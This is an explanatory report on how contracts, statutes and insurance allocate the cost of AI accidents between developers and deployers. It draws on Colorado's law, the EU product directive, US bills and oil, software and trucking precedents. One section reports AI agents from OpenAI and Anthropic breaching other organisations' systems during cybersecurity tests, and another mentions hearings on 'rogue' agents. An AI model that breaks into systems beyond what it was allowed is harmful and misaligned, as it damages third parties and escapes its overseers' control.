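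A contract term is "contrary to public policy and void" if it purports to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a company against damages "resulting from the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions" in such a case. A term that merely has that effect is also void, so companies can't avoid the ban by calling the promise something else.

Suppose rejected job applicants win $2 million from an employer and the developer of its hiring software, and the court finds the developer 60% at fault. Before the new law, if the employer had promised to reimburse the developer for everything, the employer would have borne the whole $2 million. The new law voids that promise, so the developer bears $1.2 million and the employer $800,000. If the developer cannot pay, the applicants may not receive the developer's share, because each defendant may owe only its own.

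The ban also protects developers from a deployer's misconduct, since neither company can make the other pay for its own violation. But it could hurt a careful employer that wants the software company to cover any discrimination claim the software causes. The employer's decision to rely on the software is arguably one of its "own acts", so the software company's promise could be partly void even if the employer is largely innocent.

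The law makes an exception for uses the developer did not intend. The deployer's promise to reimburse the developer remains valid if the deployer used the system for a decision the developer had not designed, marketed or contracted for, and the developer had supplied the required documents about the system. The developer also isn't liable under this part of the law for such a use.

The law may not cover many frontier developers. It excludes chatbots and similar tools that provide information if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits that use. It also excludes the maker of a component that another company built into a decision system without the maker's actual knowledge. A business that turned a general-purpose model into hiring software would then be the "developer", and the company that trained the model might be neither developer nor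 deployer. The ban would not apply to the contract between them unless a court read the words "any other contract" very broadly.

Insurance is another way around the ban, because the law does not limit anyone's right to obtain it or claim on it. A software company could buy its own cover for discrimination claims. It could also ask to become an additional insured under the employer's policy, though a court might decide that a contract requiring this has the same effect as a prohibited promise.

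The law does not affect other commercial terms, including most liability caps. Nor would it affect the earlier examples of a patient's overdose or an agent that corrupts a competitor's records, because neither involves discrimination. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, nevertheless advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately. One reason to do so is that the law voids "the provision", so a company with a single clause covering every kind of claim might have to persuade a court to keep the rest of it.

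Marmor and colleagues describe the act as lighter overall than the 2024 law it replaced, although its restriction on reimbursement clauses was new. Colorado dropped the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with compulsory risk programmes and yearly assessments, after a large AI developer sued and the federal government supported the challenge.

### The European Union's product rules

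The EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) covers many more accidents than Colorado's law, but it interferes less with contracts between companies. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

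Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the product itself, or loss of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes. A patient injured by medication software could therefore claim, but a retailer whose order records were corrupted could not.

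The company that sells the medication software is its manufacturer. If a defect in the underlying model caused the injury, the model's developer may also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable to the patient. Neither can reduce what it owes by showing that the hospital also made a mistake. A hospital that only used the software is not its manufacturer, but the patient may still have a claim against the hospital under national medical or negligence law.

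Neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The previous directive, from 1985, allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive removes that option, so an AI fault that injured thousands of people could cost a developer far more.

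Under the directive, a manufacturer that has paid the patient can recover money from others who are liable, a right called recourse. The directive leaves the details to national law, so companies can generally still agree on who bears the final cost. In the earlier hospital example, the software vendor could owe the patient the full $10 million whatever its contract with the developer says. That contract could still prevent the vendor from recovering any of the money from the developer.

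The directive has a special rule that lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek recourse from a small company whose software becomes part of the manufacturer's product. Counting related companies, the software company must have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets when it puts the software on the market. The injured person can still sue the software company.

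This exception helps a start-up that supplies a component to a large manufacturer, but not a small vendor that builds on a frontier model, because there the component supplier is the large developer, which is far too big to use the exception. The directive does not state that waivers for large component makers are invalid, though one could argue that they are, because the exception would be pointless if every company could already obtain such a waiver. The directive leaves recourse to national law, so courts in different countries could reach different answers.

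Member states must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the country's 1989 product liability act and abolish the €85 million cap. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company. The courts would interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they could, and the person might have a claim against the state for being late.

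### Two bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, for breaking express promises about a product, and for unreasonably dangerous defects. Deployers would be liable in the same way if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

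The bill would prohibit any term in a developer's contract with a deployer that waives the deployer's rights, rules out particular forums or procedures, or "unreasonably limits liability". Any such term would be unenforceable. The bill does not define "unreasonably", so a court would have to decide whether a liability cap of 12 months' fees is acceptable for a $10 million injury. The ban on ruling out forums could also invalidate compulsory arbitration clauses, which prevent the parties from going to court.

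It is less clear whether the bill would void a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer. Such a promise leaves the developer fully liable to the victim, so it arguably doesn't limit liability. The bill requires courts to dismiss a deployer from the victim's case if the developer is present and can pay, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. If the promise is enforceable, a deployer could win dismissal and still have to reimburse the developer for the whole judgment.

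If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer would be liable to the same extent as the developer. It could then seek reimbursement from the developer, including for its legal costs. That right might be valuable against a foreign developer with money, but it would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt. For instance, a blameless deployer that paid $100 million because its developer had only $10 million left would lose at least $90 million.

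The rule would give deployers a new reason to check a developer's finances before using its model, which could favour the largest developers. It would also put the risk of the developer's insolvency on a deployer that may have had no way to prevent the accident. The argument for the rule is that the victim had even less choice than the deployer, which at least selected the developer.

If both companies contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because it seems to combine two opposite rules.

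A separate draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains a similar ban on unreasonable liability limits, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). She had not formally introduced it when the firm wrote in March.

Hawley announced the second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Senator Chris Murphy in October 2026. It deals only with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply an existing computer crime law to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable, in criminal as well as civil cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)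 describes, is a separate bill.)

The bill's published summary contains no rule about reimbursement clauses, but the bill could still affect them. Courts generally refuse to let a company pass on a criminal punishment, and in California a developer could not enforce another party's promise to cover an act the developer knew was unlawful. A reimbursement clause might be enforceable for a civil claim based only on what the developer "had reason to know". In the earlier example of an agent that broke into a competitor's server, the developer and the retailer could both be liable and still dispute whether their contract made the retailer pay for everything.

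Neither bill is close to becoming law. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September closed without agreement on what to do next. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so senators would have to reintroduce both, without Durbin, who is retiring. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that a business leaders' group has called for AI liability rules.

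### Should the law void these clauses?

One argument for voiding reimbursement clauses is that many deployers never really agreed to them. A small business that needs a frontier model must accept the developer's standard terms or go to one of a few competitors with similar terms. It may not be able to estimate what an unlimited promise to reimburse the developer will cost, so a low price for the model may not be fair compensation for that promise.

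The other argument concerns safety. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argues that lawsuits will force AI companies to design products with safety in mind. Lawsuits will do this less effectively if the developer can make its customers reimburse it. Customers could in theory pay the developer for a safer model, as Coase's farmer would, but they would need to know which precautions were missing.

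Opponents worry about the cost of liability itself. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific objection to voiding clauses is that companies sometimes have good reasons to shift a loss. A large bank might agree to cover a start-up's mistakes in return for early access to its model, because the bank has far more insurance and could supervise the model closely. A strict ban would prevent that deal and might leave the start-up unable to sell to the bank.

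Prices would probably rise too, though customers would get some protection in return. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, 1,000 of them hospitals. Each hospital has promised to cover claims caused by faults in the model, at an expected cost of $1,000 a year, while the other customers face almost no risk. If the law voided those promises, the developer's expected costs would rise by $1 million a year. It could charge each hospital another $1,000, in which case the hospitals would pay about the same on average but have more predictable bills. If it had to charge everyone the same price, each customer would pay another $100, and the low-risk customers would subsidise the hospitals.

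A ban also gives the two companies more to fight about. If one has promised to reimburse the other in full, it often doesn't matter which of them caused the accident. If each has to bear its own share, they may spend years arguing over whether the accident was due more to the model or to the employee who approved its output. The evidence each produces could also help the victim sue both.

These objections are weaker against a ban like Colorado's than against one that voids every reimbursement clause. Under a ban like Colorado's, a developer can still make a deployer pay for the deployer's own faults, which keeps the deployer careful, but can't make it pay for the developer's. Such a ban can still block a sensible contract, as in the example of the bank and the start-up, so there is a reasonable case for exempting deals that two large companies have negotiated. The case for a ban is strongest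 when standard terms make a customer pay for faults it could neither see nor fix.

Even there, a ban would save the deployer no money in an accident as large as the earlier $400 million example, because the deployer would lose everything it has with or without the promise.

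## Accidents that tested reimbursement clauses

Offshore oil companies have relied on reimbursement clauses for decades, and after two disasters courts had to decide how far to enforce them. In software, disputes have mostly been over liability caps and insurers' attempts to recover what they paid.

### Knock-for-knock

An offshore platform may hold the staff of a dozen companies. An operator runs it, and contractors drill, weld, maintain the equipment and cook. These companies often agree that each will pay for harm to its own people and property, whoever is at fault. The industry calls this arrangement knock-for-knock.

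The arrangement works through matching reimbursement clauses. If the operator's mistake injures a contractor's welder, the welder can still sue the operator, but the contractor has promised to repay the operator. If the contractor's mistake injures one of the operator's staff, the operator repays the contractor. Each company then mainly needs insurance for its own workforce and equipment, whose size and value it knows. Without such an agreement, a small catering firm might need a policy large enough to cover replacing the platform.

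These clauses could weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, because a company pays nothing for the harm it does to the other companies. Suppose a contractor could spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of expected harm, of which only $500,000 would fall on its own people and property. It will not spend the money unless the operator pays for the precaution or insists on it.

Christopher Evans, a lawyer whose article the Deepwater Horizon judge cited, argued that these clauses can improve safety. Either company may have to pay for an accident that was not its fault, so both want a safe workplace. They can also cooperate on safety rules without worrying that whoever wrote a rule will get the blame when someone breaks it. His argument is strongest for explosions and fires, which tend to hurt everyone on board.

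AI developers and deployers rarely share a workplace, and most of the people an AI system might injure work for neither. Simple knock-for-knock clauses do not specify who pays for harm to outsiders, so oil companies write separate clauses for pollution.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. It killed 165 of the 226 people employed there, and 134 of the dead worked for contractors, according to the law firm CMS's note on the case, *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*.

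Each contractor had promised to reimburse the operator for the death or injury of the contractor's own employees, unless the operator was solely to blame. The operator also had liability insurance. After the operator's side settled with the injured and the bereaved, the insurers used their right of subrogation to sue the contractors in the operator's name. The legal database vLex records 146 lawsuits seeking about £130 million, an average of roughly £890,000. The courts chose seven as test cases. British Telecommunications was one of the defendants.

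One of the contractors' two main defences was that they had done nothing wrong. They argued that a contractor's promise to reimburse the operator should not apply if the contractor would not have been liable to the victim.

The insurers had already compensated the operator for its loss, so the contractors also argued that there was nothing left to reimburse. If that argument failed, they wanted to share the cost with the insurers, as two insurers do when they cover the same loss.

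The operator's side lost at trial but won on appeal in Scotland. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, also ruled against the contractors in *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc* (2002), holding that they owed reimbursement even if they were not at fault. A promise limited to a contractor's own fault would have added little, since the operator could already claim contribution from a contractor that shared the blame.

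The operator's insurance did not help the contractors either. Their contracts had not required the operator to buy it, and the Lords treated the contractors as liable before the insurers. The insurers could therefore recover their payments from the contractors. Two insurers covering the same loss would have shared it, but a contractor that promises reimbursement is not an insurer for this purpose.

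The contractors and their own insurers therefore bore the final cost of compensation for the contractors' employees, more than thirteen years after the explosion. The promises did not cover the 31 other people who died. One of the seven defendants, Norton (No 2) Ltd, was already in liquidation, so a judgment against it could be paid only from its remaining assets and any insurance.

A deployer that has promised to reimburse a developer for all claims could easily make the contractors' mistake of assuming that a payment by the developer's insurer ends the deployer's liability. On the reasoning in Piper Alpha, an insurer that paid a victim $50 million could demand the full amount from the deployer, even if the deployer was blameless. To prevent this, the deployer would need a waiver of subrogation, or a term requiring the developer to buy insurance for the benefit of both.

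### BP's promise to Transocean

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and released millions of gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig and had hired it out to BP under a contract their predecessors signed in 1998.

The contract followed the knock-for-knock pattern for people and equipment, and Transocean accepted that it was responsible for deaths and injuries among its crew and for the loss of the rig. For pollution, the contract made Transocean responsible for spills that began at or above the surface of the water, such as leaking fuel, and BP responsible for those that began below it. Since this oil came from the well, BP had to reimburse Transocean for pollution claims.

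BP admitted that it owed Transocean reimbursement if Transocean had been merely negligent, but denied owing anything if Transocean had been grossly negligent or was liable without fault. Judge Carl Barbier decided most of the dispute in *In re: Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* (2012), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

He first had to decide what the companies had agreed. BP pointed to its pollution clause, which mentioned Transocean's "negligence or fault" but not gross negligence. But another clause defined the promise to indemnify, wherever it appeared in the contract, as covering strict liability and every kind of negligence, including "gross", unless a particular clause was "specifically limited to certain causes".

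Other clauses did contain such limits. For example, BP normally bore the cost of damage to the well, but if Transocean's negligence had caused the damage, BP could make Transocean redrill the hole at 80% of its usual rate. Barbier reasoned that the companies knew how to write an exception and had not written one for pollution.

He then had to decide whether public policy allowed the promise to cover gross negligence. He found no binding precedent under maritime law, which governed the contract. Earlier decisions had refused to let a grossly negligent company use a contract to escape claims by the other party to it. Barbier treated a promise to cover third parties' claims differently, as New York's highest court had in *Austro*.

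He also thought the bargain was fair. The two companies had roughly equal bargaining power, and if either was weaker it was probably Transocean, whose market value in 2011 was $16 billion, compared with BP's $133 billion. Because Transocean carried large risks of its own under the contract, it could lose from gross negligence as easily as BP could, so the promise gave it little encouragement to be reckless.

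That last reason applies poorly to AI developers' standard terms. Transocean lost its rig and members of its crew, whereas a developer whose customers have made a broad promise to reimburse it may lose very little when its model injures a patient. A court that followed Barbier closely could therefore enforce a promise that a large bank had negotiated with a developer, but still hesitate to enforce a similar promise from a small clinic.

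Barbier refused to enforce BP's promise to reimburse Transocean for punitive damages or for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution. Courts set those penalties partly by the offender's culpability and finances, so a penalty designed to punish Transocean might be unsuitable for BP.

| Cost | Who bore it under the 2012 order |
|---|---|
| Compensation to third parties for oil from the well | BP, even if Transocean was grossly negligent |
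| Punitive damages against Transocean | Transocean |
| Clean Water Act penalties against Transocean | Transocean |
| Transocean's costs of defending covered claims | BP, but only after a decision on the merits |
| Transocean's costs of proving that BP owed reimbursement | Transocean |

BP's duty to defend Transocean extended only as far as its duty to reimburse it, and the exact scope of that duty was not yet known. Transocean therefore had to pay its own legal costs in the meantime. A deployer relying on a similar promise from a developer could run out of money before it became entitled to reimbursement.

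Barbier did not rule on BP's argument that it no longer had to reimburse Transocean because Transocean had broken the contract and increased the danger. BP said Transocean had failed to monitor the well, train its crew and maintain its equipment. Earlier cases suggested that such conduct could sometimes release a company from a promise to reimburse. But this contract required reimbursement even after a breach, and Barbier called BP's argument doubtful.

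Both companies announced that they had won. BP (2012) stressed that Transocean would have to pay any punitive damages, fines and penalties for its own conduct. Transocean replied, in a statement quoted by Energy Digital's *BP Denied Part of Gulf Spill Costs from Transocean*, that BP was responsible for "all economic damages" from the well. Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. BP had estimated the civil fines at about $3.5 billion, and gross negligence could have raised the maximum above $20 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012).

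After a trial, Barbier ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent and Transocean only negligent, so his earlier ruling on gross negligence turned out not to matter for Transocean. He put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton, which had cemented the well.

In 2013, Transocean agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2015, it agreed to pay about $212 million to settle claims for punitive damages. BP agreed to give Transocean $125 million towards its legal costs. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion.

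Without BP's promise, Transocean, with 30% of the fault, could have owed BP about $3 billion in contribution for every $10 billion of compensation that BP paid. The promise was valuable because BP had enough money to keep it, which a deployer with $60 million in assets would not have had.

### BP's claim on Transocean's insurance

BP also tried to recover money from Transocean's insurers. The drilling contract required Transocean to make BP an additional insured, and shortly after the blowout BP claimed the full $750 million of Transocean's liability cover, according to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Holds BP Not Entitled To Full Coverage* (2015). BP argued that it could claim under the policies even though the contract made it responsible for the oil.

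Part of the dispute was about a missing comma. The contract required Transocean to name BP on all its policies "except Workers' Compensation for liabilities assumed by" Transocean. BP read the words about assumed liabilities as describing only workers' compensation, so they would not limit its cover under the other policies. With a comma after "Compensation", the same words would limit all of BP's cover to liabilities that Transocean had assumed.

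A federal appeals court first ruled for BP. It then withdrew its opinion and asked the Texas Supreme Court for guidance (vLex, *$750,000,000 Missing Comma Comes Unhinged In BPs Additional Insured Claim*). On 13 February 2015, the Texas court ruled 8–1 against BP (Beveridge & Diamond, *Texas Supreme Court Rules Additional-Insured Coverage is Limited by Underlying Indemnification Agreement*, 2015).

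The court read the sentence as if the comma were there. It reasoned that a company becomes an additional insured for protection against lawsuits over risks its contractor has accepted. Transocean had accepted responsibility only for pollution from the surface, so its policies did not cover BP for oil from the well. The law firm Quarles' *Additional Insured Coverage May Be Limited By Terms of Underlying Contracts* estimated that the decision probably left BP with a $750 million uninsured loss.

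The wording of a reimbursement clause can limit a developer's insurance as well as its right to reimbursement. Suppose a deployer promises to reimburse the developer for claims caused by the deployer's own misuse of a model, and the deployer's insurance policy names the developer but covers it only for liabilities the deployer has assumed. If a fault in the model injures someone, the developer may have no claim on the policy, even if the policy covers AI.

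The result depends on the policy's wording, however. The Texas court relied on terms that tied BP's cover to the drilling contract. A policy that listed the developer as an insured without referring to any contract might give the developer more cover.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective software update that crashed 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at more than $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

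Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated soon afterwards that the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because retentions were large and policy limits were low compared with the possible loss. Even without an AI exclusion, these companies would have had to bear more than $4 billion themselves or recover it from someone else.

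Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Their contract capped liability, and CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company owed less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2% of a $500 million loss.

To recover more, Delta has to show that the cap is invalid or doesn't apply. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She dismissed Delta's fraud by omission claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. She did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly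 negligent or that the cap was invalid.

Gross negligence matters more here than it did in the Deepwater Horizon case, because it defeats liability caps more readily than it defeats promises to cover outsiders' claims. If Delta has a 20% chance of recovering $500 million and an 80% chance of recovering only the $10 million cap, its claim is worth $108 million on average before legal costs, more than ten times the cap. A developer that caps its liability at a year's fees should therefore expect customers with large losses to allege gross negligence, as Mayer Brown predicted for AI agents.

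CrowdStrike can also dispute how much of the loss it caused. Most airlines other than Delta restored their systems within hours and were back to normal in a few days. United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500 flights. United and Delta may have differed in ways unrelated to how careful they were, but the comparison gives CrowdStrike some reason to blame part of the loss on Delta's own systems. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a deployer that had no backup when a model failed.

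Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other, and both cases were pending in June 2026. Delta has so far borne most of the loss, including what its spokeswoman described as millions of dollars in refunds, hotels, food and baggage assistance for customers. Passengers have brought class actions against both companies. In May 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed judgments for CrowdStrike in two suits from Texas without giving reasons.

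One of United's cyber insurers argued in federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. It is unclear which third parties the insurer means.

The order of payment explains why the insurer would make this argument. In Piper Alpha, the insurers paid first and then recovered from the contractors. If someone else compensates the policyholder first, an insurer can refuse to pay for the same loss. The final cost should be the same either way, but an insurer that pays first risks recovering nothing.

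### Ninety-seven Blackbaud customers

Blackbaud sells software that charities and schools use to manage relationships with donors. In 2020 a hacker stole donor data from its servers and demanded a ransom. Blackbaud's customers paid for investigators, lawyers, letters to donors and credit monitoring, and then claimed on their own cyber insurance.

Travelers and three other insurers had covered 97 of those customers. They paid out more than $2.1 million and sued Blackbaud to recover it. The average payout was about $22,000 per customer, which would hardly justify a separate lawsuit if each one cost $100,000 in legal fees. Combining the claims made the total large enough to justify suing.

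All 97 customers had signed the same contract, in which Blackbaud promised to keep commercially reasonable security, have a plan for responding to a breach, notify customers within 72 hours, and use commercially reasonable efforts to reduce the harm. The insurers accused Blackbaud of leaving old servers unprotected and then shifting the investigation onto its customers.

A Delaware trial court twice dismissed the insurers' case against Blackbaud because it wanted details of each customer's losses and was not satisfied that the insurers had linked those losses to any particular promise. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on 13 February in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.* (2026). The insurers had named every customer, the customers shared one contract, one breach and similar expenses, and Blackbaud could ask for the details later.

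The insurers still have to prove that Blackbaud broke its promises, and the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling left Blackbaud free to rely on any contractual limits on damages. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) quotes a lawyer for insurers who expects further argument over liability caps, indirect losses and gross negligence.

No final outcome had appeared by the summer. Blackbaud's *Second Quarter 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a report to investors, stated that no pending claim required the company to set money aside or make a disclosure. This does not suggest that the insurers had lost or settled, because a $2.1 million claim is small for a company with $290.6 million in quarterly revenue, and Blackbaud gave immateriality as one possible reason for not disclosing a claim.

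Regulators have so far had more success than the insurers in getting money from Blackbaud. Gross reports that Blackbaud paid $3 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, $49.5 million to a group of states and the District of Columbia, and $6.75 million to California. These payments total about 27 times what the insurers had paid out. Blackbaud also reached a confidential settlement with people whose data the hacker had stolen.

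AI developers have reason to watch this case because they also sell one service to many customers on the same terms. Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer quoted by Gross, warned that nearly identical contracts make combined claims easier. She expected vendors to respond by limiting their liability or restricting subrogation. Emily Garrison, an insurance lawyer, expected insurers to examine their customers' contracts with vendors more closely, since those contracts determine what an insurer can later recover.

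Even with caps, a developer's liability can also add up when many customers claim together. Suppose 1,000 deployers each pay a developer $100,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs each of them $1 million. With a cap of 12 months' fees, each deployer can recover at most $100,000, for a total of $100 million. The developer would lose a full year's revenue from those customers, and the deployers and their insurers would still bear the other $900 million.

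### AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

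The developers in these incidents were testing their own models, so no deployer was involved. OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, but no customer had asked these agents to do anything. A clause between developer and deployer therefore could not have shifted any of the cost.

Suppose such a test caused $400 million of damage, and the developer had the $200 million policy from the earlier example. The insurer and the developer would pay $200 million each if the policy covered the accident, and otherwise the developer would pay the full $400 million. The latter result is fairly good in economic terms as long as the developer can pay, because the developer controls the test and has a strong reason to make it safe.

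Contracts with outside evaluators might still matter. Irregular, a security company that assesses AI models, helps developers design or run tests. If an evaluator set up a test badly, the developer might demand reimbursement from it. The evaluator might respond that the developer's model did the damage, so the developer should reimburse it instead. A small evaluator probably could not pay for a large accident, so its promise to reimburse the developer would be worth little, and it might not survive the accident without such a promise from the developer.

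Websites' terms of service often require users to cover losses from misuse. If a developer had an account with the company its agents attacked, that company might claim under those terms as well as in tort. Whether the terms covered an attack that nobody at the developer had intended would depend on their wording.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic compensated any of these organisations, or whether any insurer has accepted or refused a claim. The victims may have suffered losses too small to pursue, settled privately, or not yet decided whether to sue. The incidents are good evidence that an AI accident can happen without a deployer, but they provide almost no evidence about how insurers would treat one.

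### What case reports leave out

Companies usually go to court over a reimbursement clause when the wording is unclear or the sum is very large. If the wording is clear and the company can pay, it has little reason to spend years on litigation. Suppose 1,000 accidents trigger such clauses. In 950 the company pays, in 45 the two sides settle, and in five a judge decides. If judges enforce three of those five clauses, someone who reads only the judgments will conclude that 40% of reimbursement clauses fail, although companies paid without dispute in 95% of cases.

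Reported cases can also be biased the other way, making reimbursement promises look more reliable than they are. Companies rarely spend years suing one that has no money, so worthless promises rarely appear in the law reports. BP had enough money to be worth suing, and so did most of the Piper Alpha contractors or their insurers. Their cases are little guide to what happens when a start-up promises to reimburse a developer for a catastrophe and then goes bankrupt.

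Settlements keep much of the other evidence about these clauses private. Blackbaud settled confidentially with individual victims, and many disputes between AI developers and their customers would go to private arbitration. Even a public judgment seldom reveals what one company charged for taking on the other's risk, or whether the clause made either company more careful before the accident.

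## Industries where statute decides who pays first

The Piper Alpha contractors and the operator's insurers argued for more than a decade over who should bear the cost of compensation. In some industries, legislatures have settled much of this question in advance by deciding who pays the victim first and who can then recover the money. The United States has such schemes for trucks and nuclear reactors, and Britain has one for self-driving vehicles. A statute can also make an insurer pay despite an exclusion or limit what a victim can claim, which a contract between two companies cannot do.

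### American trucks

A federal form called MCS-90 stops a trucking company's insurer from refusing an injured member of the public's claim, even if it has a good reason, such as the company leaving the truck off its policy or driving it outside the agreed territory. Insurers must attach the form to the liability policies of federally regulated trucking companies, according to FindLaw's *Motor Carrier Public Liability Endorsements and Financial Responsibility Laws*. Regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, prescribe the form, so an insurer cannot write a weaker one.

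The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability* (2024) binds a trucking company's insurer to pay, up to a limit, "any final judgment" against the company for negligence in operating, maintaining or using its trucks. The insurer must pay whether or not the policy lists the truck, wherever the accident happened, and even if the company is bankrupt. If it refuses, the victim can sue it directly.

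However, every term of the policy still applies between the insurer and the trucking company, and the company must reimburse the insurer for any payment the policy alone would not have required. The limit is at least $750,000 per accident for ordinary freight carried for hire in heavy trucks, $1 million for oil and many hazardous materials, and $5 million for the most dangerous loads, such as bulk explosives.

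Suppose a company buys a second-hand truck and forgets to add it to a policy that covers only listed vehicles. The truck's driver negligently hits a car, and the motorist wins $750,000. The insurer pays the motorist in full. If the company is solvent, it repays the $750,000, so the insurer has in effect lent it the money. If the company is insolvent and has only $50,000 left, the insurer recovers at most $50,000 and loses at least $700,000.

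The guarantee covers only part of a larger judgment. The table shows who bears the final cost if the insurer's limit is $750,000. In the last row, the insurer and the motorist share the company's $50,000 in proportion to what the company owes each of them.

| Judgment and company | Trucking company | Insurer | Motorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000, solvent company | $750,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $750,000, company with $50,000 | $50,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
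| $2 million, solvent company | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $2 million, company with $50,000 | $50,000 | $731,250 | $1,218,750 |

A federal appeals court quoted in *The MCS-90 Endorsement*, a legal article, said that the insurer's duty arises "not from any insurance obligation" but from its guarantee to the public. The insurer is like a guarantor of a debt. Its main risk is that the trucking company will be insolvent, so it has reason to check the company's finances and count its trucks before selling the policy. A solvent company still has reason to drive safely because it will have to repay the insurer. A company with $50,000 has much less reason, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts.

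The guarantee does not cover the trucking company's own employees or the cargo. The form dates its limits to 1 January 1985, and American consumer prices have roughly tripled since, so $750,000 now buys about a third of what it did then.

A similar guarantee would help when an insurer excludes AI. In the earlier $400 million accident, the deployer had $60 million and a policy that excluded AI, so the developer's side bore $340 million. Suppose a statute required the deployer's insurer to pay the first $50 million despite the exclusion. The victim would collect the other $350 million from the developer's side, which is $70 million more than its share of the fault. The deployer would then owe $50 million to its insurer and $70 million to the developer's side. Its $60 million would cover half of each debt, so the insurer would bear $25 million and the developer's side $315 million. Because the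 insurer would have charged nothing for the AI risk it had tried to exclude, it would probably raise the premium the next year or stop insuring deployers with few assets.

### Britain's self-driving vehicles

Motor insurers in Britain normally pay when a driver is at fault. If a car was driving itself, there may be no driver at fault, and an injured cyclist might have to prove in court that the manufacturer's software was defective. Parliament passed the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* to avoid this. According to the Act's official notes, compulsory motor insurance has historically aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly.

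If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, the Act makes the vehicle's insurer liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Policy terms cannot limit this liability unless the software was tampered with or outdated, so an insurer could not escape it with an AI exclusion.

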